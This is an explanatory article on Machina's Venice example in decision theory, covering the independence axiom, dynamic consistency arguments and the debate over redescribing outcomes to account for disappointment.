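# Machina's Venice example: disappointment and the independence axiom

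## The example and the axiom it challenges

The Venice example is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when the results are uncertain. It is usually credited to the economist Mark Machina. In the example, a person would rather take a trip to Venice than watch a good film about it, and would rather watch the film than spend the evening at home. But if she is almost certain to get the trip and then loses it, she would rather stay at home than watch the film.

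This does not seem foolish, but it violates the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes expected utility theory as the received theory of rational choice in economics. Either the agent has made a mistake, the axiom is flawed, or the example misapplies it.

### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is what the agent finally gets, as the decision problem describes it. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to 1. The term covers more than games of chance. *Choice Under Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, treats going to graduate school as a lottery with a 10% chance of a professor's job in a top department, a 10% chance of driving a taxi, and various careers in between. A sure thing is also a lottery, with probability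 1 on a single outcome.

The prizes in a lottery can themselves be lotteries. The theory assumes that the agent cares only about her overall chance of each final prize, which is found by multiplying the probabilities through. If she must win one fair coin toss to play a second one for a bicycle, she has a 25% chance of the bicycle, and the theory treats the two tosses the same as a single draw at those odds.

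The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ, probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and a utility u(x) for each outcome:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a sum of this kind represents the preferences of any agent who meets four conditions: she can compare any two lotteries (completeness), she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C (transitivity), very small changes in probability do not overturn her strict preferences (continuity), and she obeys the independence axiom. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys independence, so if an agent clearly violates the axiom even once, no assignment of utilities to those outcomes will reproduce her preferences.

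### The independence axiom

Suppose an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. The axiom requires her to prefer A mixed with any third lottery C to B mixed with C in the same proportion. In symbols, with ≻ for strict preference:

A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C

for every lottery C and every probability p between 0 and 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list this axiom in 1944. As HET Website's *The Early Debates* recounts, Jacob Marschak proposed it in 1950 and Paul Samuelson, independently, in 1952. Edmond Malinvaud then showed that the original axioms had implied it all along.

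The usual argument for the axiom uses a coin toss. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, a survey chapter with the same title as the Ohio State notes, Machina describes an agent who must choose between A and B before a biased coin toss. If the coin lands tails, she gets C whatever she chose. If it lands heads, she in effect faces a plain choice between A and B, so it seems only rational to choose as she would have without the coin. Machina calls this a prescriptive argument because it concerns how people should choose, although economists have also relied on it when describing how people do choose.

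Some early critics thought that the axiom ruled out complementarity, where certain goods are worth more together than apart. HET Website answers them with an example of two travel agencies, one giving away a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London. If each agency instead gives out a book of London theatre vouchers 20% of the time, a customer who prefers the Paris ticket still has no reason to switch agencies. The vouchers go well with a London ticket, but she never gets both. Similarly, a film about Venice might be good preparation for going there, but the agent in the example gets one or the other.

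The axiom excludes any influence of one possible outcome on the value of another. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, calls the expected utility formula additively separable. Each outcome adds its utility times its probability to the total, and it adds the same amount whatever else the lottery might have given. The Venice example relies on disappointment, which makes the value of an outcome depend on the alternatives.

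### The trip, the film and the evening at home

The example has three outcomes: a trip to Venice, a film about Venice, and staying home. When each is certain, the agent ranks them in that order. She then has to choose between two lotteries:

- Lottery 1 gives a 99.9% chance of the trip and a 0.1% chance of the film.
- Lottery 2 gives a 99.9% chance of the trip and a 0.1% chance of staying home.

She picks lottery 2.

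The best-known version is in *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a graduate textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, where it appears in chapter 6 as "Machina's paradox". A version from Ohio State University is also credited to Machina, without naming a work of his, and uses odds of 99% and 1%, which changes only the arithmetic. Machina may have first published the example in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), but this is unconfirmed. The name "Machina paradox" also refers to some of his later, unrelated examples about ambiguity, where the agent does not know the probabilities.

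Let A, B and C be the certain outcomes of watching the film, spending the evening at home and taking the trip, and let p be 0.001. Mixing A with C gives a 0.1% chance of the film and a 99.9% chance of the trip, which is lottery 1. Mixing B with C in the same proportion gives lottery 2. The agent prefers A to B, so the axiom requires her to prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, but she prefers lottery 2.

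The conflict with the axiom requires all three outcomes. It arises because the agent ranks the film and the evening at home one way on their own and the opposite way when each is combined with a large chance of the trip. If the trip and the film were the only outcomes, an agent who always took the lottery with the better chance of the trip would satisfy the axiom, however much she minded ending up with the film.

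The trip's place in the ranking matters for the psychology but not for the derivation, because C can be any lottery. If the 99.9% chance were of a day at the dentist instead of the trip, it would be hard to see why anyone would give up the film.

Some numbers make the size of the gap plain. Let the trip have utility 100, the film 10 and staying home 0. Then:

- Lottery 1: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 10 = 99.91
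- Lottery 2: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 0 = 99.90

Both totals include 99.9 from the trip, so the difference between them is 0.001 × (u(film) − u(home)). This is positive whenever the film has a higher utility than staying home, so any utilities in the same order give the same ranking.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so setting home at 0 and the trip at 100 assumes only that the agent prefers the trip to staying home. Only the film's utility is left open. A utility of 10 means that she is indifferent between the film for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of the trip and a 90% chance of staying home. If the film's utility were 1 or 99 instead, lottery 1 would still have the higher expected utility, by 0.001 or 0.099 respectively. Lottery 1 also stochastically dominates lottery 2, because both give the same chance of the trip and lottery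 1 gives a higher chance of something at least as good as the film.

The conflict also appears in a triangle diagram that HET Website traces to Marschak. Each corner represents one outcome for certain, and every other point represents a lottery over the three outcomes. If an agent obeys independence, her indifference curves (lines joining lotteries she likes equally) are straight and parallel. Lotteries 1 and 2 lie very close to the trip corner, and the line between them is parallel to the side joining film and home and a thousandth as long. So if she prefers the film to home, she must also prefer the lottery that includes the film to the one that includes home.

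The agent's indifference curves must change slope somewhere between no chance of the trip and a 99.9% chance. If her preferences are continuous, then at some chance below 99.9% she is indifferent between the film and the evening at home as the fallback. She can prefer the film when the chance of the trip is lower than that, and the evening at home when it is higher. This pattern need not be erratic, but it violates independence.

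### Why an agent might take lottery 2

In lottery 1 the agent sees the film only if she loses the trip. She would then spend the evening looking at canals she had been almost certain to see for herself, whereas at home she could think about something else. She would feel disappointment, which comes from getting less than the same lottery might have given. Regret comes from getting less than another choice would have given, and it has little to do with this case. Both lotteries offer the same chance of Venice, so an agent who loses the trip cannot reproach herself for having picked the wrong one.

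HET Website has a similar example, set in the same two travel agencies. In this version, each agency has a 20% chance of giving the customer a free showing of a film set in Paris instead of its ticket. A customer who prefers Paris to London might now choose the London agency, because she could enjoy the film after missing a trip to London but might sit through it cursing her luck after missing one to Paris. Unlike the Venice lotteries, which offer the same trip with different consolations, these offer different trips with the same film. But in both examples, a film is worse for someone who has just lost the chance to visit the place it shows.

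*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* gives a milder case. Two lotteries offer the same chance of a week's vacation in Hawaii, but one also gives the losers a trifling consolation prize. Independence requires the agent to prefer the lottery with the consolation prize. The paper doubts this requirement because people often buy a ticket thinking only of the big prize, and such an agent would be indifferent between the two lotteries. The agent in the Venice example goes further and would rather have no consolation prize.

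### Rational choice and actual choice

Experiments could show how many people would take lottery 2, but not whether they were right to. Sugden distinguishes two ways of reading a theory of choice. On one reading, the theory only predicts behaviour, and economists should look for a better theory if the predictions fail. On the other, it is a normative account of how agents ought to choose. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended expected utility to cases where the probabilities are not given, held the normative view. Sugden quotes him as wanting his axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency".

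The two readings differ on the most famous violation of independence, which Maurice Allais published in 1953. As Machina describes it, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. The most common choices are the certain $1 million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second, but no set of utilities is consistent with both.

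Expected utility theory predicts these choices badly, but it might still be right about how people should choose. Ohio State University suggests that people may overstate the importance of small risks here and would change their minds on reflection. According to an anecdote on the HET Website, Savage himself made the contradictory choices when he first saw the problem.

That sort of excuse is harder to find for the Venice example. An agent who exaggerates the 0.1% chance will exaggerate it in both lotteries, and if she values the film and the evening at home as she does when each is certain, the film still comes out ahead. The arithmetic is also easy, so if she is irrational, it is not because she has made a mistake about the odds. She can see that the lotteries differ in only one place, agree that she generally prefers the film to an evening at home, and still want lottery 2 because of how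 she would feel if the trip fell through.

Sugden, looking for an idea of rationality that would fit Savage's theory, tentatively proposes that two decisions are inconsistent if no single set of reasons could determine both. The agent in the example has a set of reasons that explains both of her choices. She enjoys films about Venice, but not just after losing a trip there, so she chooses the film over the evening at home and lottery 2 over lottery 1. By this test her choices look consistent and the axiom looks too strong, unless her second reason means that "the film" named two different outcomes from the start.

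## The view that the preference is rational and the axiom is wrong

If "the film" names a single outcome, the agent in the Venice example really does violate independence. She may still be rational if the arguments for the axiom fail. Samuelson argued for it from the fact that only one outcome of a lottery can happen. Later writers argued that people who violate it cannot stick to their own plans.

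### Outcomes that exclude one another

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already noted that the outcomes of a lottery cannot be complements, because only one of them can occur, as Fishburn and Wakker recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*.

Samuelson came to the same view slowly. Savage first persuaded him of the axiom in 1950 with an argument about betting, and that summer Samuelson found a reason he thought more convincing. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), Samuelson credited "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". He held that a third prize that two lotteries share should have no "contaminating" effect on the ranking of the prizes that differ. On this argument, the trip cannot affect the value of the film, because an agent watching the film has not gone to Venice.

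Defenders of the preference reply that the agent knows she stood to win the trip, even though it never happens. Mutual exclusion rules out effects that require having both goods, but not effects that work through expectation and memory, such as disappointment. Samuelson's argument therefore needs the further premise that an outcome can matter only if it happens, which the Venice example directly challenges.

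### Hammond's theorem and the abandoned plan

The main argument against people who violate independence concerns choices made in stages. A decision tree is a diagram of such a problem, showing where the outcome depends on chance and where it depends on the agent's choice. In the Venice tree, the agent first has a 99.9% chance of getting the trip. If she doesn't get it, she chooses between the film and an evening at home. Planning in advance to watch the film gives her lottery 1, and planning to stay at home gives her lottery 2. She prefers lottery 2, so she plans to stay at home.

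Two principles seem reasonable for such problems. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to carry out her plan when she reaches the later choice, provided she has learned nothing she did not allow for. Consequentialism (not the ethical theory of that name) requires her choice at any point to depend only on what can still happen.

Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that the two principles together imply independence. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) sets out the reasoning. Suppose an agent prefers A to B in a plain choice. Now suppose the same choice is part of a larger tree, where she reaches it with probability p and otherwise gets C.

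1. By consequentialism, she chooses A when she gets there, because C is no longer possible.
2. By dynamic consistency, A must also have been her plan.
3. Planning A means choosing pA + (1 − p)C over pB + (1 − p)C, which is what independence requires.

With continuity added, she must maximise expected utility.

Hammond divided the assumptions differently. According to a summary of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) that he endorsed, his "consistency" condition is that the agent treats the rest of the tree as a fresh problem, which is roughly what later writers call consequentialism. He also assumed that the agent's decision rule covers every finite tree, so that he could use any of them in the proof.

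In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito retells a similar case that Howard Raiffa made in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins some prize Q. A white ball lets the agent choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. She announces her choice at 8:55, draws a white ball at 9:00 and makes the actual choice at 9:05. Raiffa asked whether her choice should depend on what Q was, and whether it should change between 8:55 and 9:05. Anyone who answers no to both has accepted independence. The agent in the Venice example answers yes to the first question, because losing the trip puts her off the film.

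An agent who violates independence but accepts consequentialism will abandon her plan. Before the draw, she plans to stay at home if the trip falls through. If it does, she considers only the remaining options, a film or an evening at home, and picks the film, as she would on any other night.

Someone who knows her preferences can make her pay for this. Ihor (2026) describes the general scheme in *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the Venice case, suppose an organiser has booked the film as her fallback, and she must pay him to change the booking.

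- Before the draw, he offers to change the fallback to an evening at home for one cent. She prefers lottery 2, so she pays.
- If she loses the trip, he offers to change it back for a dollar. She now prefers the film, so she pays again.

She ends up having paid a cent if she wins the trip, or $1.01 if she loses it and gets the film. Had she refused both offers, she would have had the same trip or film and kept her money. The first payment has to be small because it concerns a 0.1% chance, but she is worse off however the draw turns out.

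She could avoid the second payment by predicting her own behaviour, as an agent Lotito calls sophisticated does. She foresees that she would choose the film after losing the trip, concludes that she can't stick to a plan to stay at home, and settles for lottery 1. But she would still pay a cent beforehand to have the film removed from her options, although staying at home would have cost her nothing. In a comment on Ihor's post, Elliott Thornley points out that this too counts as exploitation on the usual definition, because the agent pays for something she could have had for free.

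### Risk that the agent has already borne

Machina replied to this argument in his 1989 paper on dynamic consistency. He accepted that agents should carry out their plans, but denied that agents who violate independence should follow consequentialism. Such an agent does not value each branch of a lottery separately. Under consequentialism, she would value the remaining branches as though the others had never existed, which assumes the separability she rejects. The inconsistency therefore arises because the argument uses her own preferences at the first stage and replaces them with a different sort at the second.

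In Machina's account, an agent who has come through a risk should treat it as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and not as irrelevant. Lotito shows how this works formally. When the agent reaches the later choice, she keeps the whole original lottery in view, including the branches that can no longer happen, and applies her original preferences to it. After losing the trip, she does not compare the film with an evening at home. She compares these:

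- a 99.9% chance of the trip, already borne and lost, with the film in the remaining 0.1%
- a 99.9% chance of the trip, already borne and lost, with home in the remaining 0.1%

These are lotteries 1 and 2 again, so she ranks them as she did before and stays at home. If the organiser offers to make the film her fallback again for a dollar, she declines. She has paid him at most one cent, for a fallback that she wanted then and still wants.

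In Machina's best-known illustration, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, a son and a daughter. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. This violates independence, which implies that if giving the treat to the daughter is exactly as good as giving it to the son, then any mixture of the two, including a coin toss, is also exactly as good. The mother tosses the coin and the daughter wins. The son then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again.

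If the mother followed consequentialism, she would have to agree to another toss, because the first toss is over and her options are the same as they were at the start. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. Most parents would tell the son that he has had his chance. That chance still counts after he has lost, because it makes it fair to give the treat to his sister.

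The mother's reason is fairness, whereas the agent's reason in the Venice example is how the film will feel. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note that the debate about plans has mostly concerned attitudes to risk and ambiguity, although similar considerations apply to fairness. The coin toss shows that a sensible person can let a past risk affect a present choice, but it doesn't establish whether disappointment is a good enough reason to do so.

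### Weaker conditions on later choices

Gul and Lantto find Machina's case against consequentialism compelling but think he gives up too much. They propose weaker conditions that an agent who violates independence could still be expected to meet.

One of these, weak consequentialism, concerns an agent who reaches a later choice and finds only options that she could have had at the start. If one of them was among the best options then, it must still be among the best now. Gul and Lantto argue that she has no reason to be disappointed, since she can still have what she wanted, or elated, since she has gained no new options.

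Another condition concerns combining plans. Suppose a commuter has two plans tied for best: to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good, because her best choice for a wet day should not depend on what she would do on a dry one.

Gul and Lantto prove that, for agents whose preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance, each of these conditions is equivalent to a property called betweenness. They prove the same of a third condition, which lets the agent use a different utility function for each decision tree. Betweenness means that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. On the triangle diagram, her indifference curves must be straight but need not be parallel.

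The mother violates weak consequentialism. Tossing the coin was her best option at the start, but she refuses to toss it again after the daughter wins, even though she could. Gul and Lantto set her case aside in a footnote, saying that it involves fairness and may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

The agent in the Venice example does better. When she loses the trip, she chooses between the film for certain and staying home for certain. At the start, she could not have had either for certain, so weak consequentialism does not apply to her choice. Gul and Lantto's reasoning also allows for her disappointment, because losing the trip took away something she wanted.

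Her preferences can also satisfy betweenness. Soo Hong Chew and Peter Fishburn developed models with this property in 1983. In a simple model of this kind, each outcome has a weight w as well as a utility u, and the value of a lottery is a weighted average:

V = (w₁p₁u₁ + … + wₙpₙuₙ) / (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)

Keep the utilities at 100 for the trip, 10 for the film and 0 for home. Give the film a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. On its own, the film is still worth 10 and home 0, but the ranking of the two lotteries changes:

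- Lottery 1: (99.9 + 0.02) / 1.001 ≈ 99.82
- Lottery 2: 99.9 / 1 = 99.90

She violates stochastic dominance by choosing lottery 2 although lottery 1 dominates it. Gul and Lantto assume that a consistent agent always prefers a dominant lottery, so their theorem does not cover her. Many people who reject independence would still see a violation of dominance as a mistake. Defending her choice as rational means giving up dominance too, which Machina's argument about plans does not require.

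### What happens after an unlikely event

Border and Segal (1994) raise a different problem in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*. They accept Machina's definition of dynamic consistency and consider agents with differentiable preferences, which change smoothly as the probabilities change. They show that after an unlikely event, such an agent's preferences come arbitrarily close to those of an expected utility maximiser.

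After losing the trip, an agent who follows Machina's rule still ranks her options as parts of the original lottery. They make up only a thousandth of it, so all the lotteries she is comparing lie in a tiny region of the triangle diagram, near the trip corner. In a small enough region, smooth indifference curves look straight and parallel, like those of an agent who obeys independence.

This does not lead the agent to choose the film after all. The utilities that describe her after the loss come from her preferences near the trip corner, where she ranks home above the film. With the weights used above and the trip set at 0, they are about −100 for home and −180 for the film. If someone offered her a coin toss between the two, she would value it at about −140, which is halfway, as expected utility theory requires. So she can stay at home as planned and still follow the theory almost exactly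 when facing any further risks that evening.

The result is more awkward when applied to the start of the problem. The agent has already lived through many chance events, and the exact series that led to her being offered these lotteries was very unlikely. If all those past risks still count, and her preferences over her whole life are smooth, then her preferences should already be close to expected utility before the draw. An agent who clearly prefers the film to an evening at home should then prefer lottery 1. To keep the Venice preference, she has to count the risk of losing the trip while ignoring most earlier risks. That seems natural, since people are disappointed about particular hopes, but she needs a reason for treating these risks differently, and Machina's rule does not provide one.

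The rule can also change the type of preferences an agent has. In *Uncertainty Aversion and Dynamic Consistency*, Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) applied the rule to David Schmeidler's model of choice without known probabilities. They found that the updated preferences may violate the model's axioms, although an agent who starts out averse to uncertainty remains so.

### Whether to give up consequentialism

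Ihor defends dropping independence by comparing it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before finding that geometries without it could be consistent. Hammond's theorem shows that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence, but not that an agent needs independence to avoid exploitation. Nobody can charge an agent for changing her plans halfway if she always carries them out. Ihor favours what Edward McClennen called resolute choice, in which the agent picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and follows it without reconsidering. Lotito regards this as substantially the same as Machina's proposal.

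One commenter replied that the post does a good job of showing that an agent could give up consequentialism, but a "poor job" of showing that she should. Ihor's main example is an investor who maximises the long-run growth of her wealth and sticks to that strategy. But expected utility maximisers also stick to their plans. To show that consequentialism is at fault, Ihor would need a case where an agent should stick to her original plan even though she would choose differently if she considered the remaining options afresh.

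The commenter also said that Ihor's defence of the common choices in the Allais problem was backwards. Ihor argues that a large safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk. But in the Allais problem, people take the safer option when the shared part of the two lotteries is worth $1 million, and the riskier one when it is worth nothing.

The Venice example is the kind of case the commenter asked for. An agent who looked at the options afresh would choose the film, an agent who followed her plan would stay at home, and staying at home seems the better choice. The commenter argues for consequentialism on the ground that an agent who violates it satisfies her preferences less than she could. That would be true of someone who longed to see the film and stayed at home only because she had planned to. But the agent in the example has lost the trip and does not want to see the film.

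For the same reason, she escapes an objection that Thornley takes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The objection is that a resolute agent either acts against her preferences when the time comes, which seems irrational, or changes them to fit the plan, which does not defend the preferences she started with. The agent in the Venice example does neither, since she wanted all along to stay at home if she lost the trip. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes a similar but more general argument that if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what she ultimately values, her behaviour in decision trees cannot show that she is irrational.

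But this defence depends on what the film would be like after she has lost the trip. Thornley argues that getting nothing and being disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing. If watching the film while disappointed is also a different outcome from just watching it, she can keep her preference without giving up consequentialism or independence.

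## The view that the outcomes were described too coarsely

Some defenders of the independence axiom say that "the film" describes two different outcomes, watching it on an ordinary evening and watching it after failing to win the trip to Venice. On this view, the agent's choices seem to violate the axiom only because the example treats these as the same outcome.

This move, called redescription, splits one outcome into several by adding detail. Philosophers also call it individuation or reindividuation. Howard Raiffa (1968) and Amos Tversky (1975) discussed early versions of it in connection with the Allais problem.

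### Splitting the film and the evening at home

Splitting both the film and the evening at home turns the three original outcomes into five. The agent might give them these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Trip | 100 |
| Film | 10 |
| Home | 0 |
| Home after losing the trip | −10 |
| Film after losing the trip | −20 |

Neither lottery offers the ordinary film or the ordinary evening at home, because she gets her fallback only if she loses the trip. The expected utilities are now:

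- Lottery 1: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−20) = 99.88
- Lottery 2: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−10) = 99.89

Lottery 2 has the higher expected utility, so her choice fits expected utility theory. Independence would require her to choose lottery 1 only if, after losing the trip, she preferred the film to staying at home, and she doesn't.

The new description also removes two problems that came with rejecting the axiom. Lottery 2 now stochastically dominates lottery 1, because both give the same chance of the trip and lottery 2 has the better fallback. The organiser also can no longer charge her for changing her mind. If he offers to switch her fallback to the film after she has lost the trip, she declines, because she compares the film and the evening at home as they would be that night. She keeps to her plan while considering only what can still happen. Redescription makes the lost trip part of the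 outcomes, while Machina gets the same behaviour by letting her preferences depend on it.

Disappointment produces this result only if it spoils the film more than the evening at home, by enough to reverse their order. In the table, losing the trip takes 30 off the film and 10 off the evening at home. If it took 30 off both, lottery 1 would have the higher expected utility, 99.88 to 99.87. If it didn't affect the evening at home, the agent would need to split only the film.

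Some redescriptions are hard to object to. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) retell an example from Amartya Sen, although they think redescription usually fails. An agent would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. An option she doesn't want seems to have reversed her ranking of the other two. But she has learned from the offer that her host keeps cocaine in the house, so having tea there is no longer the outcome she accepted before.

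### Ecuador, Iceland and a laptop

A discussion on LessWrong shows both the appeal of redescription and why some people distrust it. In *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, the user kilobug prefers a trip to Ecuador to a laptop, and the laptop to a trip to Iceland. Independence requires kilobug to prefer a coin toss between Ecuador and the laptop to a coin toss between Ecuador and Iceland. But kilobug prefers the toss between the two trips, because someone who knows a trip is coming can book time off work, buy a backpack and apply for a passport.

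Another user, benelliott, replied that "a trip to Ecuador" is not a proper outcome, because it leaves open whether the traveller has prepared. There should be six outcomes: each trip with and without preparation, and the laptop with and without time and money wasted on preparing for a trip. With these six, kilobug's choice breaks no axiom. Benelliott compared the mistake to using tennis to refute transitivity. Player A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, but nobody claims that transitivity applies to tennis players.

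Kilobug accepted that splitting the outcomes would restore the axioms, but said that in that case "you just don't need the axioms". A complete description of an outcome would include the agent's memory of what she was offered. The same outcome could then never appear in two different choices, so there would be no pairs of choices to which the independence axiom applied.

Benelliott agreed that complete descriptions of outcomes always differ, and defended the axiom by comparing it to geometry. No desk has a perfectly straight edge, but treating the edge as straight is usually accurate enough. Similarly, the memory of other options usually matters so little that an agent can ignore it. As a rule of thumb, Benelliott suggested that an agent can ignore the other outcomes once she knows the result, but should account for any decisions she has to make while waiting for it.

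The Venice example is an exception to this rule, because the disappointment begins when the agent learns the result. It is also a harder case than Ecuador, where anyone can see the differences, such as a passport and a packed bag. Watching the film after losing the trip differs from simply watching the film only in how the agent feels.

### The threat of emptiness

Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) contains a more precise form of Kilobug's complaint, with a recipe for making any circle of preferences consistent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. She can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". If she ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom, her preferences no longer form a circle.

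The same method works for independence. Suppose an agent prefers the film to an evening at home, but when she has a 99.9% chance of a day at the dentist, she would rather have the remaining 0.1% chance be of the evening at home than of the film. She can give no reason for this. But if she counts "film after escaping the dentist" as a separate outcome and ranks it below staying at home, her preferences are as consistent as those in the Venice example. If agents can redescribe outcomes without limit, no pattern of preferences violates independence.

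This problem is most serious for people who think rationality is only a matter of consistency. David Hume held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not being unreasonable. Moderate Humeans likewise allow any single preference and object only when an agent's preferences are inconsistent with each other. If she can always make her preferences consistent by describing the outcomes more finely, moderate Humeans can never object.

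### Broome's justifiers

The best-known attempt to limit redescription comes from the philosopher John Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*. His main example is Maurice, whose preferences go in a circle:

- He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him.
- He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him.
- He prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

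Maurice thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured, so cowardice is not a concern in that comparison. His preferences seem reasonable, and redescribing the outcomes makes them consistent. He ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down the mountains. Maurice cares about what else he could have chosen, whereas the agent in the Venice example cares about what else she might have won. In both cases, a consideration affects an outcome in one comparison but not in another.

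To accept Maurice's defence without accepting the same defence from everyone, Broome proposes a principle of individuation. It treats two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them, which he calls a justifier, could rationally lead a person to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, under a rational requirement of indifference, people may describe outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between any two that do not differ by a justifier.

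Both rules imply that the agent with the dentist is irrational. Under the principle of individuation, watching the film after escaping the dentist is the same outcome as watching the film ordinarily, so she violates independence. Under the requirement of indifference, these are separate outcomes, but she must be indifferent between them. She must also be indifferent between staying at home after escaping the dentist and an ordinary evening at home. She should therefore prefer the film to staying at home even after escaping the dentist, and she does not.

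According to Filipović, whether something is a justifier depends on whether it changes how good the outcome is. Broome says in his preface that the book is about good rather than preferences, and that a person's good may or may not depend on what she prefers. One chapter, *The Coherence of Good* (1991), argues that the relation "better than" satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. So Maurice cannot create a justifier just by caring about something. He has one if staying at home really would be cowardly and the cowardice would make that outcome worse.

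Either rule requires a judgement about which differences could matter to a rational person, and that judgement cannot be derived from consistency alone. It also implies that some preferences are irrational on their own, which a moderate Humean denies. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument and quotes his 1993 conclusion that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences, so anyone unwilling to go that far has to accept that rationality involves more than coherence.

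### Whether disappointment is a justifier

If disappointment is a justifier, the film after losing the trip is a different outcome from the film on any other night, and the agent's preference obeys independence. If it isn't, she must value the film and the evening at home as she would on any other night, so she has to prefer lottery 1 and her choice of lottery 2 is irrational. Broome's principle rules out the view that she is rational and the axiom is wrong, because anything that makes her preference rational also splits the outcomes. This protects independence from every counterexample of this kind, but who counts as rational now depends on the list of justifiers.

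There is a good case for including disappointment in the outcomes. A miserable evening is worse than a pleasant one on almost any view of what makes an evening good, even if the disappointment is unreasonable. Someone with an irrational fear of flying still has a worse flight than a calm passenger, and can sensibly take the train. If disappointment did not count, the agent in Machina's example would have to choose a fallback that she knew she would hate. Filipović asks what Maurice would gain by giving up an option he values more in order to be rational, and the same question applies to the agent in Machina's example.

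Broome's treatment of the Allais problem also involves bad feelings. Someone who turns down a certain $1 million and wins nothing will bitterly regret it. Someone who wins nothing in the second pair of lotteries would very probably have won nothing with the other lottery too, and so has little to regret. If the regret is a justifier, winning nothing is a different outcome in each pair, and the common choices satisfy independence. The agent in the Venice example feels disappointment rather than regret, but a test based on how good the outcome is treats the two feelings alike, as long as each makes the outcome worse.

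The objection is that people can have feelings about almost any choice. Filipović describes an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return on his shares. Herb hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and hates buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. His preferences go in a circle for no good reason. If every unpleasant feeling is a justifier, Herb is rational too, and the axioms again risk ruling nothing out.

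Broome does not accept every appeal to context. Filipović reports another of his examples, in which comparing an option with different alternatives brings different considerations to mind without changing how good the option is. A critic might say that losing the trip likewise leaves the film just as good as before and only changes what the agent is thinking about.

That seems wrong about the Venice example. The agent would think about the lost trip for the whole film, and this would make the evening bad. Herb's case is different because he cares only about returns, and his hatred of an investment does not change what it earns. But if the agent would forget her disappointment ten minutes into the film, she has no justifier and should take lottery 1.

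José Luis Bermúdez remarked that such cases quickly become unclear, and Filipović takes this up by changing the Maurice example to bring it closer to Venice. Maurice now expects to watch a documentary about mountains at home, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see real ones. Filipović suspects, but is not sure, that Broome would not accept this as a justifier, and thinks the uncertainty shows that the theory is circular. We need to know whether the silliness makes staying at home worse to know whether it counts, and to know that, we need to know whether Maurice can rationally treat the two evenings as different. And if silliness counts while Herb's hatred does not, Broome needs a list of "rationally allowed feelings".

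The circularity seems less troubling when a feeling is plainly painful, since we can judge that misery is bad without a theory of preference. The need for a list is harder to avoid. In this variant, Maurice could also avoid feeling silly by staying at home and watching something else, which is close to what the agent does when she gives up the film.

### Leaving the description to the agent

Three other writers look for a limit in the agent's own attitudes. In 1996 James Dreier tried to rescue moderate Humeanism with what he called non-practical preferences, which rank outcomes that the agent could never choose between. Maurice's new ranking implies that he prefers staying at home after turning down Rome to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he stays at home when mountaineering is on offer, he has turned down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine staying at home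 without being a coward and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he had never noticed the circle, or did not care how the options were paired, Dreier would call him irrational.

The agent in the Venice example passes this test because she can imagine the film without the disappointment, and she would prefer it. She passes even though she cannot choose between an ordinary showing of the film and staying at home after losing the trip, since she has either lost the trip or she hasn't.

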